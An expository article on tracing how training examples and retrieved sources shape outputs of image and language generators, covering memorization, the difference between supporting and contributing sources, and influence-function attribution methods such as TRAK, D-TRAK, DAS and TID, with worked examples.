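# Tracing and limiting how training data and retrieved sources reach AI-generated media

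## How a source can reach a generated output

Generative AI models produce images, text, music and video. Each model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by running the model over a training set of many existing pictures, pages or recordings. After training, a user types a request, called a prompt, and the model generates a new item of the same kind. Some systems also search a collection of documents or images when the request arrives and pass the results to the model. A particular photograph or article can therefore shape an output through the weights, the search, or both. It is hard to work out when that has happened and how much of the original reached the output, partly because people use the same few words for different relations between an output and its source.

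### How diffusion models and language models generate

Diffusion models dominate image generation and also produce video and sound. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, sum up the idea as "noise in, data out". The standard training recipe goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training photograph $x_0$, which to a computer is a grid of numbers. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draw a grid of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

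$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that shrinks as $t$ grows. At step 1 the mixture is nearly all photograph. At step 1,000 the multiplier on the photograph has fallen to about 0.006, and a viewer would see only static. The network receives the mixture and the step number and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. The training program then computes the squared error,

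$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

which is the gap between true and guessed noise at each point of the grid, squared and added up. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes this error smaller, and moves on to another photograph, another step and fresh noise.

The network estimates the noise added to a photograph, and subtracting the exact noise recovers the photograph. At the noisiest steps, the input contains almost no information about the photograph, so an estimate accurate enough to recover it must use information stored in the weights.

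To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a portion of it, adds a little new noise, and repeats until step 1. Text-to-image models train on pictures paired with captions so that the caption can steer each estimate. During generation, they usually make two estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them, a technique called guidance. Most large generators now use a variant called flow matching. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that the network in this variant predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move, instead of the noise itself. Training pictures influence the network in the same way in both methods.

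A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. In greedy decoding, the rule always picks the most probable token, which in principle yields the same text every time. Other rules draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

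A language model can usually continue a text in many ways, but sometimes one continuation has nearly all the probability. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) prompted Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B with the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". The top token at each step had a very high probability, and the model reproduced text from the first Harry Potter book word for word.

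### One photograph, two routes

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a lighthouse with the caption "Storm light, Pell Point", and a developer collects both for a training set. The picture may come up several times during training, with different noise added each time, and each pass slightly changes the model's weights. Afterwards, nobody can identify which weights hold the picture. Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build models typically do not know what a model retains or where.

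The effect of these nudges depends on the rest of the training set. They may combine with nudges from thousands of other lighthouse pictures, so that the network learns a general pattern of towers and sea. Or the network's error on this picture and caption may become so small that the caption alone is enough to reproduce the picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) analyzes the second outcome mathematically, assuming that the network's predictions are the best possible on average and stay within bounds. Under these assumptions, if the error on the pair is low enough, the network's estimate of the finished image matches the training image with high probability at the first denoising step, when the input is still pure noise. Guidance then exaggerates whatever distinguishes the picture from the average of the training set.

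The second route does not change the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for AI-Generated Content* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called the retriever searches a store of documents or images for items relevant to the user's request. A generator then receives the request together with the retrieved items. If the lighthouse picture is in the store and a user asks for a lighthouse in a storm, the retriever may fetch the picture and pass it to the image generator as an input. Some systems place the retrieved item alongside the prompt, while others merge it into the generator's internal computation partway through.

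To search by content, the retriever needs a way to compare pictures. A neural network turns each image into a descriptor (also called an embedding), a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that summarises what the image shows. Images with similar content should get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$ if one draws them as arrows:

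$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. To look for copies, researchers use the same measure to compare a generated image with every training image and take the highest score. The score depends on the descriptor, since one that summarises subject matter will rate two photographers' views of the same lighthouse as close, while one that tracks fine detail may not.

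An operator can control and trace retrieval more easily than training. Deleting a picture of a lighthouse from the retrieval store prevents later requests from fetching it, but removing it from the weights requires changing the model. The operator can also log what the retriever fetched, while training leaves no comparable record of which examples mattered. But the log proves only that the picture was available to the generator. If the picture was also in the training data, a lighthouse in the output could have come from either retrieval or training.

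### Four questions that people confuse

Someone who says that an output "comes from" a source may be answering any of these:

1. Does the output resemble the source? Replication is the appearance in an output of a source, or a recognisable part of one.
2. Did the source cause the output? The influence of a training example is the amount by which the output would change if the developer had left that example out.
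3. Could someone get the source out of the model on demand? A model has memorized an example if its weights allow an exact or near-exact reproduction, and extraction is the deliberate act of obtaining one.
4. Does the output name the source, in a citation or a credit line?

Two outputs can match even though no source connects them. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, divided a collection of face photographs into two non-overlapping sets and trained a separate diffusion model on each. With 100 photographs or fewer per set, the models reproduced their own training pictures. With 100,000 per set, the two models, started from the same noise, produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled the photographs in either set. A face from the second model could therefore look like a copy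 of one from the first, even though the first face played no part in making it. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats the result with 30,000 faces per set and with different network designs.

*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) traces the match to the random numbers that the program adds during generation. Separately trained models make similar images only when those numbers are the same. A match therefore does not prove a common source. But customers of two rival products would not normally share the same numbers, so these experiments give no reason to think that such coincidences are frequent in ordinary use.

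In the face experiment, the training photographs together set the model's weights, but replacing all of them with different ones left the output almost unchanged. This suggests that no single photograph did much to cause it. A source can also have an effect that nobody could spot by looking. For example, the lighthouse picture might improve how a model renders light in fog, and so change its picture of a street lamp.

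Memorization is a property of a model's weights, whether or not the source ever appears in an output. Llama 3.1 70B still encodes passages of Harry Potter when a user asks it for a recipe. A company can also filter known text out of a model's outputs, so that customers never see a book that could easily be extracted from the weights. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Replication in an output, which they call regurgitation, is a sign of memorization but can also occur without it. For example, a RAG system that pastes in a paragraph from an article it has just fetched replicates the article, even if the article appeared after training ended.

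When someone extracts a text from a model, some of that text may come from the instructions they gave. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick contains the day's *New York Times* if one follows exact enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a general-purpose tool, is better at producing some outputs than others because of its training. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious form of the objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. Extraction attacks often supply part of the work they recover, as when researchers prompted models with passages of *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of it. This objection is strong when a prompt of several paragraphs returns one sentence, but much weaker when half a sentence returns a page, because the prompt didn't supply the rest of the page.

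An answer can cite a source it did not use. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered a fact, such as a date, in the passages that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system had fetched, then asked the question again. If the answer still gave the original fact, it must have come from the model's weights. Across six models, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims. In the four larger models, at least 89% of those claims still cited a fetched passage. An output can also use a source without citing it. For example, an image generator that reproduces a whole source image will ordinarily not credit it.

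### Supporting and contributing sources

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, provide terms for the last confusion. A supporting source, which they call "corroborative", agrees with the output. You can check this by comparing the two texts, without examining the model. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would support it, including documents that neither model had processed.

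A contributing (or "contributive") source causally shaped the output. For training data, the counterfactual test compares the actual model with one trained on everything except that source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish between measuring how far the model's loss on the output, a measure of how improbable the output is under the model, would shift and checking whether the output's content would change. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Judged by content, a web page contributed if the model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would answer "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. The two comparisons can disagree, and methods based on loss sometimes flag training documents whose content has nothing to do with the output.

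The counterfactual test can miss contributions when many sources state the same fact. If fifty pages in the training set state the moon's diameter, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so by this test none of them contributed, although the answer came from them as a group.

Some tools called "attribution" measure a source's influence on an output, while others measure only similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training documents by their similarity to an output in the model's internal representation, and expressly does not claim influence. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores training images against a generated one without using the model's weights, so it returns the same scores for every model trained on that collection. The paper's defence is that people can often tell which pictures inspired an image without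 knowing how it was made. That may be true, and the scores may be a good guess at influence, but they cannot establish how a particular model produced the image because they do not depend on the model.

### What depends on the answers

A scheme to credit or pay creators needs a complete list of contributing sources, and the list must be the same each time the calculation is run. Privacy depends mostly on what can be extracted from a model, so a medical photograph that a stranger could extract is a problem even if no ordinary user has ever done so. Readers need a supporting source to check a claim and a contributing source to find out why the system made it.

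According to Haviv and colleagues, copyright infringement in US law requires protected expression, copying, and no exception such as fair use. Copying involves access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected parts. Substantial similarity is a legal judgement, which a cosine similarity score can't settle. A novel's protection can extend to its characters and plot, so an output may infringe without repeating a sentence, while a factual news report is protected only against near-verbatim copying. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts in Germany and England have disagreed about whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy.

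Several kinds of evidence address different questions about how sources reach outputs. Influence functions and related calculations estimate each training example's effect on a finished model without training a new one. Retraining without chosen examples tests the effect directly, but it takes so much computation that it is mostly limited to small models. Researchers also probe released systems and count the copies they obtain, which gives a minimum for how many the systems can produce. Mathematical proofs can limit how far a model's outputs drift towards a work if their assumptions hold, as in the guarantee called near access-freeness. Experiments on RAG systems alter the retrieved documents and record how the answer changes. Court records show what companies have admitted or claimants have proved about particular works, under legal standards and based on the evidence the parties chose to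 present.

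## Calculating which training examples influenced an output

The counterfactual test would need 50,000 more training runs to rank 50,000 training pictures by their effect on a generated image of a lighthouse. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the outcome of each run from the existing model. Most methods for image generators start from the influence-function formula and either reduce the computation it needs or change what it measures.

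### Removing one example, step by step

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, a list of $d$ numbers, and let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be its loss on training example $j$. For a diffusion model, this is the squared error of the noise estimate, averaged over noise levels. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta)$$

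Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, derive the formula by fading example $j$ out gradually. Subtract a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of its loss, and let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the weights that minimise what is left:

$$L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_j(\theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model, while $\varepsilon = 1/n$ removes the example from the sum, so $\theta(1/n)$ is the model trained without it.

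At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Write $\nabla$ for the gradient, which lists the slope with respect to each weight. Then for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta(\varepsilon))$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla \ell_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j$$

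$H$ is the Hessian, a $d$-by-$d$ table of the second derivatives of $L$, which measure how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. Where this curvature is high, a small change in the weights would sharply raise the loss over the whole training set, so removing one example barely shifts them. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this by dividing the example's gradient by the curvature.

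Finally, choose a measurement $m(\theta)$, such as the model's loss on the generated lighthouse. A small shift in the weights changes $m$ by the shift in each weight times the slope of $m$ in that weight, added up. The superscript T marks this multiply-and-add operation. Following the initial direction all the way to $\varepsilon = 1/n$ gives the influence function:

$$m(\text{without } j) - m(\text{with } j) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m^{\mathsf T} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_j$$

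If $m$ is the loss on the generated picture, a positive result means the model would do worse on that picture without example $j$.

### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$ that fits the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with squared loss $(\theta - x)^2$. The best value is their mean, 3. Let the measurement be $\theta$ itself, so that $\nabla m = 1$. The slope of the loss on the 6 is $2(3-6) = -6$, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the answer by

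$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-6) = -1$$

But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

The 6 pulls the answer upwards and, like any data point, also helps to hold it in place. The formula removes the pull but keeps the stiffness of all three numbers. The other two supply only two thirds of that stiffness, so the answer moves one and a half times as far as the formula predicts. The exact path, $\theta(\varepsilon) = (3 - 6\varepsilon)/(1 - \varepsilon)$, starts with a slope of −3 and gets steeper, while the formula extends the starting slope in a straight line to $\varepsilon = 1/3$.

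Statisticians correct for this with the leverage $h_j$, the share of the stiffness that example $j$ supplies. Here $h = 1/3$, and dividing the prediction by $1-h$ gives −1.5, which is exactly right because the curvature of a squared loss is constant. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of this correction for logistic regression, a simple classifier, where it is a close approximation. In an average of a million numbers, each would have a leverage of one in a million, and the correction would be unnecessary. But in a linear model the average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so it may not be small in a network with hundreds of weights for every training picture.

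### A table too large to invert

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model that generates 32-by-32-pixel images. With 35.7 million weights, the model is tiny by commercial standards, but its Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. At four bytes each, they would take up roughly five petabytes.

A deep network's Hessian can also have directions of zero curvature, for which no inverse exists, or negative curvature, for which the inverse points the wrong way. Researchers therefore usually replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as linear in the weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss. This matrix has no negative curvature. They also add a small positive number, called damping, to each diagonal entry so that the inverse exists.

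Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses the network's structure to make the matrix smaller. It handles each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that block with two tables of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the loss gradients at its outputs. Inverting the two tables gives the inverse of the approximate block. Using two small tables this way requires treating inputs and gradients as statistically independent, which they generally aren't. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that EK-FAC noticeably improved their estimates.

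TRAK compresses the gradients instead. It treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values, so that a list of slopes can stand in for each training example. It then multiplies each list by a table of random numbers, which shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand or tens of thousands. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the products between lists, and those products are what the formula needs. If $\phi_j$ is the shortened list for example $j$, $\phi$ the one for the output, and $\Phi$ the table that stacks all the training lists, the score is

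$$\phi^{\mathsf T}(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_j\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ depends on how wrong the model still is about example $j$. At a length of 32,768, the largest that Zheng and colleagues used by default, the table to invert takes up about four gigabytes. Park and colleagues also average the scores over several trained models.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step adds. The leverage-style correction adds little. Linearising the network and projecting its gradients can each add a lot, and the resulting ranking can differ substantially from the true one. But examples with a much larger true influence than others still get much larger scores, so TRAK can produce a good shortlist even when the order within it is unreliable. The main proofs assume fewer weights than training examples, but the small model above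 had 35.7 million weights and at most 50,000 training pictures.

The cheapest approach leaves the Hessian out. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, give the common simplified form of a method called TracIn:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{output}}^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla \ell_j$$

This product is large when a training step on example $j$, which moves the weights against $\nabla\ell_j$, would also reduce the loss on the output. It doesn't account for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights. Suppose both gradients have a slope of 10 in a direction with curvature 100, perhaps overall brightness, and a slope of 2 in a direction with curvature 1, perhaps the shape of a lantern room. TracIn adds 100 for brightness and 4 for the lantern room. Dividing by curvature turns these into 1 and 4. The model would have learned about brightness from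 thousands of other photographs anyway, so the divided values are a better guide to what would change if this photograph were missing.

### What is special about diffusion models

Because a diffusion model's loss is an average over noise levels and random draws of noise, researchers have to estimate its gradient from a sample. Sampling 100 noise levels per picture takes five million gradient calculations for a training set of 50,000 pictures. Zheng and colleagues trained their model with 200 passes over the training pictures, which would take ten million calculations for a set of that size, so attribution can take about as much computation as training.

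Choosing what to measure is harder for an image generator than for a classifier, which outputs a probability for each label. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the most natural measurement to be the log of the probability that the model generates the picture, but in diffusion models that probability is hard to compute, and its gradient is harder still. They tried three substitutes: the training loss on the picture, a lower bound on its log-probability, and the probability of the particular sequence of denoising steps that produced it. The gradient of the training loss predicted how the lower bound would change after retraining better than the gradient of the bound itself did. Similarly, the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower noise level better than the lower level's own loss did. In principle neither should happen, and both suggest that errors elsewhere in the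 approximation are large enough to outweigh the benefit of choosing the right measurement.

A finished picture also doesn't show the order in which its features appeared. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method now known as Journey-TRAK, which scores training examples separately at each denoising step. At a given step, the partly denoised picture could still become many different finished pictures, and the network estimates their average in a single jump. Journey-TRAK measures the loss on this estimate at the matching noise level, then uses TRAK's formula to score each training picture.

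In one example, a model trained on small photographs generated a horse in steps numbered from 1,000 down to 0. The chance that the finished picture would show a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. Horses began to appear among the training pictures with the most positive scores around step 575, and also among those with the most negative scores after step 500. Georgiev and colleagues explain that by then the picture was certain to be a horse, and the remaining influence concerned details such as its colour. A brown horse in the training set would work against generating a white one. Because the same photograph can help at one step and hinder at another, a single total across all steps would hide these changes.

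### Why the wrong measurement worked better

Zheng and colleagues began by applying TRAK to finished pictures, with the training loss as the measurement. This was the obvious choice, since they wanted to predict changes in that same loss. They then found by accident that other quantities did better. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's noise estimate:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \lVert \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$$

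This amounts to treating the true noise $\epsilon$ as zero. The new quantity would be unsuitable as a training objective, because a network that minimised it would output only zeros. Yet D-TRAK predicted the ordinary loss of retrained models better than attribution based on the ordinary loss did, with a rank correlation of 0.24 against 0.15 for generated pictures in one set-up. Even using the plain average of the network's output values worked well.

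The gradients give a clue:

$$\nabla \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 = 2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^{\mathsf T}\nabla\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \nabla \lVert \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 = 2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\mathsf T}\nabla\epsilon_\theta$$

Both contain $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which measures how each weight affects the noise estimate. The ordinary loss multiplies it by the network's remaining error, and D-TRAK multiplies it by the estimate itself. If the true noise at one pixel is 1.00 and the network estimates 0.98, the multipliers are −0.02 and 0.98. If the true noise were 0.96 instead, the first would be 0.02 and the second would still be 0.98. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that D-TRAK keeps more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$. They also tried mixtures of the estimate and the true noise as multipliers. Accuracy was lowest for the mixture that corresponds to the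 ordinary loss, and it rose as they moved away from that mixture in either direction.

That fits the conjecture, but they offer no formal explanation, and unstable multipliers can't be the whole cause. Averaging over more noise levels should remove the instability, yet going from 10 levels to 1,000 only cut D-TRAK's advantage on generated pictures from about threefold to about one and a half times, where it stayed.

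Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue that the loss is the wrong measure because it compares each model's estimate with the true noise, when the aim is to compare two models with each other. In their example, a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. After retraining without the cats, it generates a dog from the same starting noise. The picture has changed completely, but the loss may be much the same, because the new model is as good at dogs as the old one was at cats. The example works if each model's loss is measured on its own picture. On the original cat picture, the loss would probably be higher for the retrained model, which has never seen a cat.

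Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) therefore aims at the squared difference between the two models' noise estimates for the generated picture, with example $j$ and without it:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta\setminus j}(x_t,t) \rVert^2$$

The method estimates the second model with a single corrective step, including the leverage term from the worked example. The true noise drops out of the expression. Lin and colleagues argue that D-TRAK succeeds because it also removes the true noise, by setting it to zero. But D-TRAK also reduces each estimate to one number. The estimates (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same squared size, 25, so D-TRAK would register no change between them, although their squared difference is 2. In a small test of the argument, Lin and colleagues regenerated 60 pictures after removing 1,000 random training examples. The change in a picture had a correlation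 of 0.49 with the change in the noise estimates and only 0.26 with the change in loss. Squaring the difference removes the score's sign, so the score can flag a training picture as important but can't show whether that picture made the output more or less likely.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the curvature matrix. D-TRAK's new measurement also changes the gradients of the training images, which TRAK uses to approximate the Hessian. The substitution may therefore have helped by correcting a poor curvature estimate. The Gauss–Newton matrix they prefer doesn't include the true noise, so it needs no such correction. With that matrix and EK-FAC, the ordinary loss beat D-TRAK in all of their comparisons.

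### Comparing the models' scores

A newer estimator helps to separate the two explanations. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, base their method, TID, on what they call the score discrepancy. In this context, the score $s_\theta$ is the direction in which a noisy picture should move to become more probable. In the diffusion models described earlier, it is the noise estimate with its sign reversed and its size rescaled. TID takes the generated picture $\hat{x}$, adds noise of strength $\sigma$, and aims to measure how far apart the scores of the two models would be:

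$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert s_\theta(\hat{x}_\sigma) - s_{\theta\setminus j}(\hat{x}_\sigma) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noise strengths and noise draws. For a standard noise-predicting model this is close to what DAS measures, but DAS relies on the probability theory of that one kind of model. Every common variant has a score, including flow matching, so the TID definition applies to them too. So far Liu and colleagues have tested it on only one variant.

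As usual, the calculation linearises the network, estimates the weight change with one step, and handles the curvature with K-FAC. It uses the same noise for the generated picture and every training picture, because different random noise would itself make the gradients differ. It also scales the gradients so that examples with large ones can't dominate. To keep the computation manageable, it differentiates the sum of the network's output values. Different outputs can have the same sum, as (3, 4) and (4, 3) do, so the estimator doesn't fully compare whole pictures as the definition requires. This brings back some of the problem that Lin and colleagues found in D-TRAK.

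Liu and colleagues then swapped out one component at a time, removed the top-ranked pictures, retrained, and measured how much the generated pictures changed. With the curvature method held fixed, using the ordinary loss as the measurement lowered accuracy by 9.3%, and using D-TRAK's squared size lowered it by 2.5%. Switching to the type of curvature matrix that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend lowered it by 5.1%. The leverage correction made a difference of less than 1%. D-TRAK's measurement therefore still outperforms the loss when the curvature doesn't depend on the choice of measurement, which supports Lin and colleagues. The curvature matters too, though the matrix that is supposed to be better founded did worse here. This was one small dataset, and the test scored methods by changes in the pictures, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored predictions of the loss. The best measurement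 may depend on whether one wants to predict changes in the pictures or in the loss.

TID still has to repeat its work on the training set for every new picture. Rival methods that make the model unlearn the picture and measure which training examples' losses rise have the same limitation. TIDE, a distilled version of TID, avoids this by learning to imitate TID's rankings.

### Parts of a picture, concepts and trajectories

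Someone who generates a lighthouse in one painter's style under a sky in another's may want a separate list of sources for each part. Georgiev and colleagues produce such a list by drawing a mask around one part of the image and ignoring the loss outside it. In their examples, the highest-ranked training images were relevant only to the object inside the mask. This method can isolate an object such as the lighthouse, but not a style that covers the whole image.

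*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* also works region by region, but by comparing pictures directly. The idea comes from a formula for the best possible denoiser on a fixed training set. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, this denoiser guesses which training picture $z_j$ lies underneath, and weights each candidate by

$$w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_j\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

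where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the noise level as before and the weights add up to 1. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and two candidates lie at squared distances of 1 and 3, they get 88% and 12%. Applied to whole pictures, such a denoiser could only return training pictures. The method therefore applies the weights to small patches, and gives each training picture the total for its best-matching patches. A repeat at lower resolution captures broad shapes. A patch of plain grey sky will match thousands of photographs, and the formula divides the credit among them.

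For features without a location, Li and colleagues studied which parts of the network have useful gradients. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 600 pictures, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, and then prompted it to combine them. Gradients from some layers were better for finding pictures with the right style, and gradients from others were better for finding the right background. Their method learns how much importance to give each group of weights for each purpose. Because it has no correct answers to learn from, it starts by treating the top of an existing method's ranking as correct, then refines the ranking. The test counted only the 20 matching pictures as the true sources of, say, a beach, although Stable Diffusion had probably been trained on many other pictures of beaches before the fine-tuning.

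In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolate a concept by running the network twice on the same noisy picture, once with the full prompt, such as "a watercolour dog", and once with the concept replaced. The difference between the network's internal activations in the two runs is its response to the concept. They record how the size and direction of this response change over the denoising steps, do the same for every training picture, and rank the training pictures by how closely their trajectories match the generated picture's. Two training pictures with the same total response can get different scores if the response comes early for one and late for the other.

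To test it, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles, which it had never seen. When they asked about shape, the top-ranked training picture was a triangle 91% of the time. This is a good result for separating shape from colour, but any blue triangle counts as correct, whether or not the model would have drawn a worse triangle without it. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, the test can confirm that a training picture supports the concept, but not that it contributed.

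### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed that the trained weights sit at the single lowest point of the loss, but deep networks have many equally low points. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Developers also stop training before the slope reaches zero, as Li and colleagues note, so the formula estimates a shift from weights that further training would have changed anyway. Damping keeps the arithmetic stable, but somebody has to choose the amount. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely with too little. Finding the right amount takes many retrained models, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. Their own K-FAC method was much less sensitive to the amount of damping. However, it systematically erred by predicting that removing a group of examples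 would often lower the loss on a generated picture, when removal nearly always raised it.

Random seeds are another difficulty. Two training runs on the same data start from different random weights and take the pictures in a different order, so they produce different models. The effect of removing one photograph can easily be smaller than the difference between two such runs. Researchers deal with this by averaging over many runs. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, averaged their scores over 100 trained checkpoints for their smaller dataset. The average describes a photograph's typical effect under a training recipe, but a photographer with a complaint about one picture from one company's model needs to know the effect in a single run.

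Examples also act jointly, but nearly all of these methods score a group by adding up its members' individual scores. In the earlier example of 1, 2 and 6, the formula gives +2/3 for removing the 1 and −1 for removing the 6, a total of −1/3. Removing both leaves only the 2, so the true change is −1. Better individual estimates wouldn't solve this, because even the exact changes from removing each number alone, +1 and −1.5, add up to −0.5. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such sums often underestimate a group's influence.

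Duplicates are the extreme case. If two agencies supply the same lighthouse photograph, both score zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this better by averaging what a contributor adds over all possible sets of other contributors. If the photograph is worth 1 to the model and a second copy adds nothing, each agency adds 1 when the other is absent and 0 when it is present, so each gets one half. But twenty contributors form more than a million sets, and each set requires training a separate model.

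Lu and colleagues reuse the full model instead of training a new one for each set of artists. To value a set, they generate pictures only from prompts containing those artists' names or tags, then measure the quality or variety of the results. They train a simpler model to predict these measurements and compute the Shapley values from it. The method assumes that a model trained only on those artists would produce nearly the same pictures from the same prompts. If the full model learned to depict fog from one artist's work, that artist would get no credit for fog in pictures generated from prompts for another artist.

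With enough training data, each example may have little influence on an output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on random halves of a dataset and computed the probability of the same generated pictures under each model. Once the dataset was large enough, the probabilities were almost identical whichever half they had removed. Similarly, Kadkhodaie and colleagues' separately trained models generated nearly the same faces. Ranking individual photographs by influence then means comparing very small effects, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider their estimates too inaccurate for uses such as copyright disputes, where the size of the effect matters.

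## Testing attribution by retraining without the examples

An attribution score predicts what a model would do if its developer had left out a training picture. Researchers can check this directly by retraining the model without the picture. But random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single picture, so they remove hundreds or thousands at a time. One test removes the highest-scoring pictures and checks whether the new model can still make the generated image being traced. Another removes pictures at random, many times over, and checks whether the scores predict which removals most reduce the model's ability to make that image.

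### Removing the highest-scoring pictures

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues ran the first kind of test on a model trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. They generated 110 pictures and used each attribution method to rank the training photographs for each picture. For each ranking, they deleted the top 500 photographs and trained a new model from scratch on the rest, then did the same with the top 1,000 and the top 4,000. Testing one attribution method therefore takes 330 new models, three for each picture.

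They measured how much the loss on the generated picture rose. They also ran the new model with the same caption and starting noise, and compared its picture with the original. One comparison used descriptors from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

Comparing images from the original and retrained models makes sense only because separately trained models tend to produce similar images from the same random numbers. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed a random 40% of the training pictures, retrained, and got images very similar to the original model's. If removing a few hundred chosen pictures changes an image much more than removing as many random ones, the chosen pictures must have influenced that image more.

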